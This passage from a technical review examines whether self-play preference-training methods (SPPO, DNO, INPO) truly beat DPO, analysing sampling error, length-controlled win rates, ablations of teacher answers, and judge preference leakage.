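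Snorkel's checkpoint is therefore the baseline to use for a claim that SPPO beats iterative DPO, though it is imperfect because its answers are 26% longer than SPPO's. This length difference is why SPPO's raw lead almost disappears while a two-point LC lead remains, and the LC lead depends on the length regression being right. When each model sampled 16 answers and PairRM picked the best, SPPO led by 2.16 LC points and 0.08 raw points.

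SPPO scored 23.3 on Arena-Hard against Snorkel's 20.7, and 7.59 on MT-Bench against Snorkel's 7.58. The MT-Bench lead is one or two points in total over 160 graded answers. Wu and colleagues give no Arena-Hard score for their own DPO run.

SPPO's highest score comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose LC win rate rose from 22.92% to 38.77%. The 15.85-point gain shows that training on PairRM's preferences helped this model, but with no DPO model reported beside it, we can't tell whether SPPO helped more than DPO would have.

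### What 805 prompts can show

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are a sample of what people might ask a model, and another 805 would give somewhat different win rates. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If each verdict is simply a win or a loss, and p is the win rate over n prompts, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.31 and n = 805, the standard error is 0.0163, or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured 31% is compatible with a true value from about 28% to 34%.

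The judge's actual verdicts are probabilities. For a given average, probabilities can't be more spread out than wins and losses, so the formula gives an upper limit on this error.

A gain is a difference between two such rates, and both have errors. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

standard error of the difference = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Whether SPPO has a clear raw lead depends on the choice of baseline. SPPO scores 31.02% and Snorkel 30.22%, and the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. The lead of 0.80 points is about a third of one standard error, far too small to distinguish the two models. Against the DPO run by Wu and colleagues, SPPO's raw lead is 3.5 standard errors in round 3, or 2.9 if DPO's better second-round score is used.

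The errors are not independent, because both models answered the same prompts, some of which are hard for both, and were compared with the same reference answers. A paired analysis takes the difference between the two verdicts on each prompt and computes the standard error from those 805 differences. If the two sets of verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, this standard error is about 30% smaller than one that assumes independence.

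Pairing the verdicts by prompt would still leave SPPO's raw lead over Snorkel within sampling error. If each verdict is treated as a win or a loss, the lead is about 6 of the 805 prompts. If the two models had different outcomes on 200 prompts, with SPPO winning 103 and Snorkel 97, the standard error of the lead would be √200, or about 14 prompts. It would fall to half the lead only if the models had the same outcome on all but about ten prompts. Pairing could make a real difference for larger leads, but it requires the verdict on each prompt, which a table of averages doesn't include.

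The LC win rate needs a different calculation. AlpacaEval's software prints a standard error beside it, which it computes by predicting the chance of winning on each instruction at equal length and dividing the standard deviation of the 805 predictions by √805. With the length term at zero, each prediction is σ(θ + ψγ), and only the instruction's difficulty γ varies. The printed error therefore leaves out the uncertainty in the model's strength θ and in the coefficients ψ for difficulty and φ for length, all of which the regression estimates from the 805 verdicts on the model.

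If ψ were zero, for example, every prediction would be the same and the printed error would be zero, even for a model tested on ten prompts. To get a real sampling error, an analyst can repeatedly draw 805 prompts at random with replacement, refit the regression and recompute the LC rate, then measure the spread of the resulting rates. To compare two models, the analyst should use the same prompts for both in each draw.

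Without the verdicts, the win-loss formula is the only way to estimate the standard error of an LC lead. The estimate is rough because the regression can make the true error larger or smaller. By this estimate, SPPO's LC lead over Snorkel is 1.0 standard error, and its lead over the other DPO run is 2.0 standard errors in round 2 and 2.9 in round 3.

Arena-Hard scores come with a sampling interval, which is about two points either side for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In an unpaired comparison, two models with intervals that wide would need to differ by about 2.8 points to distinguish the gap from sampling error, so SPPO's 2.6-point lead over Snorkel is slightly too small.

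### DNO's controlled run and its 33% headline

Rosset and colleagues ran two main experiments with DNO, but only the controlled one, which used UltraFeedback's prompts, has a DPO baseline. In that experiment, three rounds of DNO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 10.76% to 22.59% LC and from 6.99% to 24.97% raw. Offline DPO raised the same starting model to 19.49% LC and 18.22% raw. GPT-4 Turbo was both DNO's preference oracle and the judge.

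DNO's raw lead of 6.75 points equals 3.3 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. If the two models' verdicts had a correlation of 0.5, a paired analysis would raise the figure to about 4.7 standard errors. DNO's answers averaged 2,228 characters against 1,884 for offline DPO, and adjusting for length removes more than half of the lead. The remaining length-controlled (LC) lead is 3.10 points, or about 1.5 standard errors on the same rough measure.

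The DPO baseline differs from DNO in several ways. It made four passes over 42,000 pairs of answers that other models had written for UltraFeedback. DNO generated about 214,000 new pairs over its three rounds, from its own answers and GPT-4 Turbo's. Practical DNO uses the DPO loss, so its lead cannot come from a difference in the loss.

In a variant called DNO-Lookahead, Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three DNO rounds, shuffled them and trained the original model on them in one pass. It scored 18.58% LC and 18.28% raw, almost the same raw score as offline DPO on the old pairs. Using the new pairs in successive rounds gave 24.97%. The benefit seems to come from training in rounds, with the model learning from answers it has just produced and its latest version as the reference.

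Rosset and colleagues did not include iterative DPO, which also works in rounds, as a separate baseline. Their controlled experiment is evidence that DPO works better in rounds than on a fixed dataset, but it doesn't compare a game-based method with iterative DPO.

The MT-Bench scores complicate this reading because DNO-Lookahead did best in the experiment, with 7.70, compared with 7.48 for DNO and 7.38 for offline DPO. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts.

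Self-play alone did not guarantee a gain over DPO either. The paper also tested SPIN, a self-play method that treats every answer from the teacher model as better than every answer from the model in training. SPIN scored 16.18% LC, 3.3 points below offline DPO.

The 33% in the paper's abstract comes from the second experiment, which ran for six rounds on 600,000 prompts, about ten times as many as the first. The final model scored 33.05% length-controlled and 34.38% raw. Neither offline nor iterative DPO has a result on the larger prompt set, so it is unknown what DPO would have scored there.

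The abstract by Rosset and colleagues also mixes two measures when it reports a 26-point gain, from a raw win rate of 7% to an LC win rate of 33%. Measured consistently, the gain is 22.29 points LC or 27.39 points raw. The starting model had also received only one pass of supervised fine-tuning. Two more passes would have brought it to 15.90% LC without any preference training, and the gain over that baseline is 17.15 points LC.

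More prompts did not help at first. After three rounds and about 300,000 prompts, the larger experiment had an LC win rate of 21.81%, slightly below the controlled experiment's 22.59% with 60,000 prompts. Most of the later improvement came in round 5, when the LC win rate rose from 22.93% to 32.06%. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 6.75 in the same round and ended at 6.97, barely above the starting model's 6.88. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the number of prompts in each, but they did not test this thoroughly.

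### INPO against iterative DPO and SPPO

Of the three methods, INPO has the largest lead over iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues ran INPO, SPPO and iterative DPO from the same supervised fine-tuned model, with the same preference oracle. They then repeated the comparison starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on both benchmarks. Each cell gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the Arena-Hard score.

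| Starting model | Preference oracle | Before training | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 8-billion-parameter preference model | 16.0 / 10.2 | 28.5 / 29.6 | 32.8 / 29.2 | 42.6 / 37.8 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry reward model | 16.0 / 10.2 | 28.3 / 24.2 | Not run | 37.6 / 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Not labelled | 24.8 / 21.2 | 35.4 / 37.1 | 39.2 / 37.9 | 41.8 / 42.5 |

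In the first row, INPO leads iterative DPO by 14.1 LC points, about six standard errors on the rough measure, and by 8.2 points on Arena-Hard. Sampling error cannot explain gaps of that size. Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 27.7%, which is the Arena-Hard gap divided by DPO's score of 29.6. Reading 27.7% as percentage points would more than triple the gap.

When training starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO's LC lead over iterative DPO shrinks to 6.4 points, or 2.6 standard errors, and its Arena-Hard lead shrinks to 5.4 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier preference training left less room for improvement. INPO does about equally well from either starting model, and its LC lead shrinks mainly because iterative DPO scores 6.9 points higher from the instruct model.

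These runs also include the DPO comparison that SPPO's own Llama-3 experiment lacked, though they use different prompts. From Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO gained 14.4 LC points and iterative DPO gained 10.6, about three quarters as much. SPPO's advantage was 3.8 points from that model and 4.3 from the fine-tuned model, both less than two standard errors. On Arena-Hard, SPPO was 0.8 points ahead of iterative DPO in one comparison and 0.4 behind in the other.

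Zhang and colleagues tuned INPO more than iterative DPO or SPPO, as far as their paper's appendix shows. For INPO, they tried five values of β, the coefficient that keeps each new policy close to the last, between 0.002 and 0.1. They followed the workflow published by Dong and colleagues for iterative DPO and the official code for SPPO, and report no search for either. This probably put DPO at less of a disadvantage than SPPO, because DPO's settings came from the workflow that INPO also followed, while SPPO's came from experiments with PairRM, a much smaller oracle.

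Trying five values can raise a score by luck. Suppose all five were equally good, their errors were independent, and the choice was based on AlpacaEval score. The best of the five would be about 1.2 standard errors, or 2.0 points, above its true value. The real effect may be smaller, because Zhang and colleagues don't say which score they used to choose, and errors on shared prompts are correlated. Two points would make little difference to a 14.1-point lead over DPO, but would account for most of INPO's 2.6-point lead over SPPO when training starts from the instruct model.

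Comparisons between versions of INPO need the same caution. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original reference model lowered the main run's LC win rate from 42.6% to 41.6%. That difference is less than half a standard error, though Zhang and colleagues call the penalised version better "by a clear margin". In their favour, the penalised version scored higher on all three benchmarks with both oracles, but those six results come from only two pairs of trained models, so they are not independent.

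### Newer scores and a changed judge setting

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, start from a fault they found in SPPO's training data. PairRM often declares a near-certain winner between two answers that mean almost the same thing. Their method, S-SPPO, measures the similarity S of the two answers with a separate text encoder and pulls the win-rate target towards one half:

new target = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P̂ − 1/2)

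If PairRM gives an answer a win rate of 0.90 and the similarity is 0.95, the new target is 0.52. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two answers. The starting models, prompts and oracle are the same as in the SPPO experiments.

Chen and colleagues scored the models with two configurations of the AlpacaEval judge, which they label "GPT-4" and "GPT-4 Turbo", although both configuration files have GPT-4 Turbo in their names. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are below, with the LC win rate first and the raw win rate second.

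| Model | "GPT-4" configuration | "GPT-4 Turbo" configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.92 / 22.57 | 28.31 / 28.52 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 38.77 / 39.85 | 44.79 / 46.84 |
| S-SPPO, round 3 | 40.95 / 46.52 | 47.46 / 52.19 |

Within a column, S-SPPO leads SPPO by 2.2 or 2.7 LC points, about one standard error. Its raw leads are 6.7 and 5.4 points (2.7 and 2.1 standard errors), but S-SPPO also writes longer answers. Comparing S-SPPO's 47.46% with the 38.77% that Wu and colleagues published gives an LC lead of 8.7 points, but most of that comes from the change of configuration.

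S-SPPO's row shows how much the configuration matters. Its average answer length is 2,287 characters in both columns, so both scores are probably for the same answers. Yet its LC win rate rises by 6.5 points from one column to the other, three times its lead over SPPO in the first column. SPPO's rise of 6.0 points is harder to interpret because its average answer length also changed, from 2,066 to 2,128 characters.

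The S-SPPO paper adds little new evidence about DPO. All its results for iterative DPO on Mistral-7B match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal, and it reports no iterative DPO results for Llama-3 or the second configuration. S-SPPO's Mistral model reached an LC win rate of 30.84%, which is 4.5 points, or about two standard errors, above Snorkel's DPO model. Chen and colleagues write that S-SPPO doubled the starting model's LC win rate from 14.72%, but 14.72% is the raw win rate. The starting LC win rate was 17.11%, so the increase was 80%.

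On Arena-Hard, they describe a "severe performance collapse" in SPPO's Llama-3 model. Its score fell 1.2 points, from 31.0 in round 1 to 29.8 in round 3. Each score has an interval of about two points, so the drop could easily be noise. S-SPPO's 31.5 is too close to SPPO's 29.8 to settle which model is better.

The 29.8 compares with 37.9 for the SPPO model that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested on the same version of Arena-Hard. Their iterative DPO model scored 37.1. The two groups trained with different prompts, Zhang and colleagues used a much larger oracle for SPPO, and the groups may also have run the benchmark differently. Such differences between experiments can affect scores more than the choice between SPPO and DPO does within one experiment.

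An LC win rate above 40% is not in itself a sign that a model has benefited from self-play or general preferences. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports 44.7% for a model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct using neither. The method is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers. Its score is above SPPO's published 38.77% and both of INPO's best results, 41.8% and 42.6%, but the experiments were separate, so this doesn't establish that SimPO is the better method.

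### Results on tests with fixed answers

The papers also report results on tests that have correct answers and need no judge. These tests cover school mathematics, factual knowledge and common sense, so a model could write more helpful answers without scoring higher on them. The differences between methods are much smaller on these tests than on the judged ones.

SPPO's Mistral model averaged 66.40% over six such tests, against 66.31% for Snorkel's DPO model and 64.52% for the DPO run by Wu and colleagues. SPPO's and Snorkel's models differed more on individual tests. Snorkel's model led on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 60.83% to 58.45%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SPPO scored 42.68% and Snorkel's model 36.77%, while the starting model had scored 41.93%, so SPPO seems to have preserved mathematical ability that iterative DPO lost.

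That advantage was not consistent in the INPO experiments. Starting from the fine-tuned model, iterative DPO scored 81.3% on GSM8K, SPPO 80.9% and INPO 80.8%. Starting from the instruct model, INPO scored 76.8% and iterative DPO 74.2%. Across all six tests, INPO averaged 60.0% against DPO's 58.8% from the fine-tuned model, and 57.9% against 57.2% from the instruct model. The instruct model had already averaged 57.8% before this training.

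DNO's results have no DPO row for comparison. Rosset and colleagues found that the average over six tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5% in the controlled experiment, while the GSM8K score fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

### One training run for each score

The standard errors above account for randomness in the prompts but not in training. Training with another seed would give different sampled answers, different preference pairs and a different final model. The result tables in the SPPO, DNO, INPO and S-SPPO papers give one score for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

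If s is the standard deviation between runs of the same method, and each method has one run, the error of a difference becomes

√( (sampling error)² + 2s² )

The published tables are not enough to determine s. The two iterative DPO runs on Mistral-7B ended 4.1 LC points apart, but they may have used different settings as well as different seeds. If s were 2 points, the total error on DNO's raw lead over offline DPO would rise from 2.0 to 3.5 points, and the lead would drop from 3.3 standard errors to 1.9. The most robust published LC lead over DPO is INPO's 14.1 points when training starts from the fine-tuned model. It would stay above two standard errors unless s were almost 5 points.

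Repeating the training is the only way to find out. With five runs per method and s at 2 points, the error from training would fall from 2.8 to 1.3 points. Adding prompts would not reduce this error, because it would only make the measurement of the same two models more precise.

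## Separate the algorithm from teacher answers, response length and a shared judge

Repeating a training run would show how much of a gain is luck, but not which part of the training produced it. DNO's score could come from the game it is derived from, the GPT-4 Turbo answers in its training data, longer responses, or a judge that also served as the preference oracle. Tsai and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating these causes, because they rebuilt DNO-Prct and removed parts of it one at a time. They published the study in 2026 but ran all the experiments in the second half of 2024, with the models of that time.

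### DNO rebuilt on two other models

Tsai and colleagues followed the published procedure for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using GPT-4o both to judge preferences and to write the gold responses. They trained with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

They compared the models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using GPT-4o as the judge. AlpacaEval's standard judge and opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard or in the DNO, SPPO and INPO papers. The table gives the LC and raw win rates against GPT-4o and the average answer length in characters.

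| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Length | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71 / 35.51 | 2,237 | 6.77 / 5.47 | 1,375 |
| Offline DPO | 37.02 / 37.58 | 2,173 | 7.05 / 5.85 | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.01 / 43.04 | 3,281 | 9.94 / 10.64 | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57 / 44.66 | 3,626 | 13.62 / 13.45 | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32 / 48.26 | 3,786 | 18.44 / 18.53 | 7,506 |

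DNO's final LC lead over offline DPO is 8.3 points for Llama and 11.4 for Mistral, or about 3.4 and 7 standard errors on the rough win-loss measure. The advantage that Rosset and colleagues found is therefore not limited to their starting model. But this comparison has the same weakness as theirs. Both methods used the DPO loss, but the DPO baseline learned from answers that older models had written and GPT-4 had rated, while DNO learned from fresh answers, GPT-4o's ratings and GPT-4o's own responses.

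Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama with SPPO and with online DPO, which samples new pairs throughout training. The two runs ended at 31.28% and 29.92% LC, both below the starting model. DNO's 14-point lead over SPPO may reflect limited tuning, because the only setting they tuned for either method was the learning rate, and they tried only two values. In their experiments that choice alone moved win rates by 5 to 10 points. Wu and colleagues had trained SPPO at a tenth of the lower value, although the best rate may differ with low-rank adaptation. In other experiments SPPO raised a similar Llama model by 14 to 16 LC points. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about SPPO or online DPO from these runs, which had too little tuning to support one.

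### What the teacher's answers contribute

GPT-4o wrote the winning answer in 51% of the new pairs in Llama's first round and 28% in its third. For Mistral, the share fell from 67% to 23%. To test what these gold responses contribute, Tsai and colleagues trained Llama without them in a separate series of runs. In two other runs, they kept the gold responses but changed the rule for pairing them. All scores below are against GPT-4o.

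| Training pairs | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| Gold response always marked as the winner | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the gold response won | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |

Without gold responses, the LC score falls by 6.9 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The raw score, which measures how often the judge preferred the model's actual answers, falls by only 0.9 points, about a third of a standard error. Almost all of the drop from removing the teacher therefore appears only after the length adjustment.

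Average length alone does not explain the gap. Another run, which used gold responses and three sampled answers per prompt instead of five, averaged 2,700 characters per answer and had a raw score of 41.37%. Both figures are close to those of the run without gold responses, but its LC score was nine points higher, at 45.96%. Either the regression estimated a different effect of length for the two models, or their answer lengths varied differently around a similar average. The evidence that gold responses help therefore depends on the length adjustment being right, and Tsai and colleagues did not validate it for such long answers.

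DNO without a teacher and offline DPO have nearly equal LC scores (36.97% and 37.02%), but this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because their other scores differ. DNO without a teacher leads by 3.3 points on the raw win rate against GPT-4o. Against the June 2023 GPT-4, it trails by 11 points on the LC win rate and leads by 12 on the raw one. The two runs also had different training data and training budgets.

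Tsai and colleagues name two missing runs. The first is offline DPO with the training budget of the ablation series. The second is offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same starting model, number of updates, pairing rule, gold responses and prompt coverage. The second run would show whether sampling new answers in later rounds adds anything beyond a single batch of teacher-rated data.

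A complete test of the teacher's role would need four runs with the DPO loss, covering one round and several rounds, each with and without gold responses. Tsai and colleagues have only the two runs with several rounds. Testing the losses derived from the game would also require training on the same pairs with the SPPO or INPO loss.

The number of sampled answers is more informative about self-play. In DNO's theory, an answer's value is its win rate against other answers from the current policy. If the model writes only one answer per prompt, every training pair compares that answer with GPT-4o's. Tsai and colleagues' run with one answer per prompt reached 44.90% LC and a raw score of 39.68% with 6,733 pairs. Their run with five answers per prompt reached 43.90% LC and a raw score of 41.77% with 68,524 pairs. Comparisons among the model's own answers seem to have added little to the score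 in this experiment.

Rosset and colleagues tested a version of DNO in which the gold response won every pair, but none without gold responses. That version reached 21.61% LC, against 22.59% for full DNO, and kept 92% of full DNO's gain over the starting model. In the re-implementation, the same restriction kept only 51% of the gain.

Rosset and colleagues also trained their starting model to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers. After four passes, its LC score had risen only from 10.76% to 11.62%. In their experiment, the teacher's answers helped far more when used as one side of a comparison than when the model learned to copy them.

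Other details of the procedure mattered as much as the teacher. Removing the replay of pairs from earlier rounds lowered the LC score by 9.9 points and the raw score by 3.5, compared with a run from the same starting checkpoint. The filter for large rating margins had much less effect. Raising the minimum margin from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the LC scores in that series stayed within 2.4 points of each other.

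All of these are single runs, and scores for the same procedure can differ by several points within the study. The full procedure scored 48.26% raw in the main experiment and 41.77% in the ablation series. In the margin series, which had its own scripts and a limit of 2,000 training steps per round, the standard two-point margin scored 37.72% LC, 6.2 points below the ablation series' full run. A change of scripts and training budget can therefore matter almost as much as removing the gold responses, which lowered the score by 6.9 points.

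Some gains that papers credit to a new loss may come from training on the current model's own answers. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lanchantin and colleagues, in which updating the model that generated training answers only every few steps worked as well as fully online training and much better than offline training. A 2024 study by Tang and colleagues also pointed to sampling from the current model, because data coverage and quality did not by themselves explain the advantage of online methods. In the re-implementation, DNO without gold responses still finished 5.3 LC points above its starting model. Sampling from the current model can explain why a self-play method beats offline DPO, but it can't explain INPO's 14.1-point lead over iterative DPO, since both methods did it.

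### Longer answers and what the adjustment can repair

Mistral's answers grew from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506 in three rounds of DNO. Llama's grew less, and partly because of a few very long answers. Its final-round answers averaged 3,786 characters, but the median was 2,796, and about 5% reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Rosset and colleagues saw a similar jump in the answers they sampled for training, which went from an average of 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361 after the next. They suspected that the model was exploiting a preference for length and wished they could control it better.

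It is unclear why the answers got longer, since Mistral's gold responses averaged less than 1,500 characters and the scoring rubric reserved its top marks for concise answers. Training with the DPO loss can make answers longer because length gives the model another way to widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers. But the offline DPO runs used the same loss and hardly changed the length, so repeated rounds of training on the model's own answers probably contribute.

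The LC adjustment can correct for moderate growth in answer length. Wu and colleagues trained an IPO model for comparison with SPPO, and its answers grew from 1,693 to 2,660 characters between the first and second rounds. Its raw win rate rose by 2.6 points, while its LC win rate fell by 2.7. A working adjustment should produce this result if the judge rewards length.

To estimate the effect of length, the regression needs prompts on which the length difference varies, including some where the two answers are about equally long. Suppose instead that a model's answers are so much longer than the opponent's that the length term tanh(d / s) is about 0.96 on every prompt. If we ignore the difficulty term, the predicted chance of winning is σ(θ + 0.96φ). A raw win rate of 18.5% fixes the sum inside the brackets at −1.48, but not its two parts:

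- With φ = 0, length has no effect and the LC win rate is 18.5%.
- With φ = 0.5, θ is −1.96 and the LC win rate is 12.3%.
- With φ = 1, θ is −2.44 and the LC win rate is 8.0%.

All three fit the verdicts equally well, so AlpacaEval's penalty on large values of φ would favour the first, which leaves the score almost unadjusted.

The length-control regression barely changed the final Mistral model's score, which was 18.53% raw and 18.44% LC. Perhaps either GPT-4o did not reward the extra length, or too few answers were short enough to show its effect. Telling which would require the length difference and verdict for each prompt.

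Another Mistral run gives a rough idea of how much gain is possible without such growth in length. Tsai and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on highly rated answers and then applied DNO. The final answers averaged 2,030 characters. The LC win rate was 12.58%, and the gain was half that of the run with 7,506-character answers. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the fine-tuning had lowered Mistral's score before DNO began.

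The adjustment also changes only the score, so people who use the Mistral model would still receive answers more than five times as long as before, including any repetition or padding. A more direct test would compare win rates on prompts where the two models' answers are about the same length, or give both models the same word limit. Tsai and colleagues recommend matched-length comparisons but did not run them.

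### A different opponent changes the order

How offline DPO ranks against DNO depends on the opponent. The table gives the Llama models' scores against GPT-4o and the June 2023 GPT-4, with GPT-4o as the judge in both cases.

| Model | LC against GPT-4o | LC against June 2023 GPT-4 | Raw against June 2023 GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71 | 49.64 | 62.19 |
| Offline DPO | 37.02 | 66.40 | 54.12 |
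| DNO, round 1 | 39.01 | 61.44 | 68.45 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57 | 64.87 | 71.37 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32 | 70.18 | 74.60 |

Against GPT-4o, offline DPO has a lower LC score than every DNO round. Against the older GPT-4, it scores higher than the first two rounds, and the final round's lead over it shrinks from 8.3 points to 3.8. Rankings can reverse like this whenever preferences do not follow a single score, but sampling error could explain part of this reversal, since offline DPO leads the second DNO round by only 1.5 points, less than one standard error.

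The raw scores suggest that the length adjustment may also be responsible. Against the older GPT-4, offline DPO scores 8.1 points below the starting model on the raw measure but 16.8 points above it on the LC measure. The two models' answers differ in average length by only 64 characters, yet the adjustment lowers the starting model's score by 12.6 points and raises offline DPO's by 12.3. An analyst should inspect the fitted length coefficients for both models before relying heavily on the changed order.

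The result of Mistral's last round also depends on the opponent. Its LC win rate rose from 13.62% to 18.44% against GPT-4o but slipped from 38.67% to 38.20% against the older GPT-4. Tsai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gold responses make the model write more like GPT-4o. As judge, GPT-4o may treat such answers differently when comparing them with its own.

### One model in several roles

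In these experiments, a language model can label the training pairs, write gold responses, supply the opposing answers on the benchmark, and judge the result.

| Experiment | Preference oracle | Gold responses | Opponent | Evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, Rosset and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| DNO rebuilt, main runs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o; June 2023 GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
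| DNO rebuilt, open-weight oracles | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Mistral Large | Not recorded | GPT-4o; June 2023 GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | PairRM | None | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |

Research on self-preference, including 2024 papers by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues, has found that language models used as judges tend to favour their own outputs. On the benchmark, this bias alone would hurt the trained model, because its answers are compared with the judge's own. But training on the judge's answers and verdicts may make a model write more like the judge, and so win comparisons it would otherwise lose. The judge's own answer may also deserve a high rating, and the scores alone cannot separate merit from bias.

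In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how far a judge favours models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, producing three versions of each. Both models started without instruction tuning, so that they would not already have learned from another chatbot's answers. The researchers then compared the versions in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which a different group developed, with each of the three large models as judge.

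Let Wᵢᵢ be the win rate of the version trained on model i's answers when i judges, and Aᵢ the average of that version's win rates under judges i and j. The preference-leakage score for the two is

leakage score = ½ · [ (Wᵢᵢ − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (Wⱼⱼ − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ ]

Suppose each version wins 60% of the comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Both averages are 50%, and each own-teacher win rate is 10 points, or a fifth, above the average, so the score is 20%. These are the results, averaged over the two benchmarks:

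| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Tsai and colleagues cite this study for an average leakage score of about 24% when the judge and the data generator are the same model, and about 3–9% when they are different models from the same family. The 24% matches the result for one pair of teachers with Mistral-7B, but the average of all six results is 15%. In a symmetric case like the example, a score of 23.6% means that a version wins 61.8% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38.2% under the other, so the score is not the number of points to subtract from a win rate.

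The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that those judges are unbiased. The measure compares two judges, so a bias that both share cancels out, and GPT-4o and Llama may favor similar responses.

The effect could also differ in size in DNO. Li and colleagues' main experiment trained each model only on one teacher's answers, while DNO learns from pairs that include many of the model's own answers. They found that leakage grew with the teacher's share of the training data. In the original DNO experiment, copying GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised the LC score by less than a point, which is some evidence against a large effect from imitation alone. DNO's preference training could still teach the model more of the judge's preferences than copying did.

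The runs with open-weight oracles partly test whether the gains depend on GPT-4o's ratings. With Llama 3.1 70B labelling the pairs, Llama 3.1 8B reached a 40.13% LC win rate against GPT-4o and kept 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o's labels. With Mistral Large as the oracle, Mistral 7B reached 16.30% and kept 82%. Both runs kept about 94% of the gain in raw win rate. Much of the improvement evidently does not need GPT-4o's ratings.

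It is unclear how much of the rest is leakage. GPT-4o may be a more accurate oracle, or its labels may have trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4o prefers as judge. Tsai and colleagues didn't change the judge, and the unrecorded gold responses could have come from GPT-4o. If Llama and GPT-4o prefer similar answers, as Li and colleagues' results allow, Llama's labels would also be a weak control. The smaller Llama model outscored the 70-billion-parameter model that labelled its pairs on three of the four win rates, which is a reason not to treat these scores as a general ranking of ability. Tsai and colleagues also note that an output that was the same for every prompt has reached 86.5% LC on AlpacaEval 2.0.

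Leakage matters for the comparison with DPO because the two methods were exposed to the judge differently. In the re-implementation, the offline DPO model learned from GPT-4's ratings of older answers, while DNO learned from GPT-4o's ratings and responses. If the developers kept both models' benchmark answers, a judge from an unrelated developer could compare them again without any new training. If DNO led by 8 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 3 with the other judge, 5 points of its lead would depend on the choice of judge. Unrelated judges can disagree for reasons other than leakage, so a drop with several of them would be stronger evidence of leakage than a drop with one.

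### How separate PairRM is from GPT-4

SPPO's developers have a reasonable reply to this objection, because their oracle was not the judge and they used no gold responses.

PairRM's training data weakens this reply. Wu and colleagues describe the data as human preferences, but LLM-Blender, the project behind PairRM, lists UltraFeedback among the six datasets on the model's page. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, including its own, since it was one of the 17 models that wrote them. The other datasets include human comparisons, such as Chatbot Arena votes, so PairRM learned from both human and GPT-4 preferences. SPPO's prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so when PairRM compared SPPO's new answers, it may already have been trained on GPT-4's ratings of other answers to the same prompts.

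This link to the judge is weaker than in DNO. PairRM doesn't write answers for SPPO to imitate, and GPT-4's ratings were only part of PairRM's training data. Li and colleagues' scores for related models don't apply directly, because those models write the training answers. Training SPPO with a preference model that learned only from human comparisons would show whether the GPT-4 ratings matter.

Using the same oracle for SPPO and iterative DPO helps protect their comparison from leakage of GPT-4's preferences. Snorkel's model and Wu and colleagues' own DPO run also learned from PairRM, so any GPT-4 preferences reflected in its outputs reached all three models. Leakage could therefore inflate SPPO's 11.4-point gain over its starting model more easily than its 2.1-point lead over Snorkel's model. It could still affect that lead if SPPO fits PairRM's outputs more closely than DPO does. INPO's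 main comparison with iterative DPO also uses a shared oracle.

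## Ask whether one judge can tell a Nash policy from a reward maximiser

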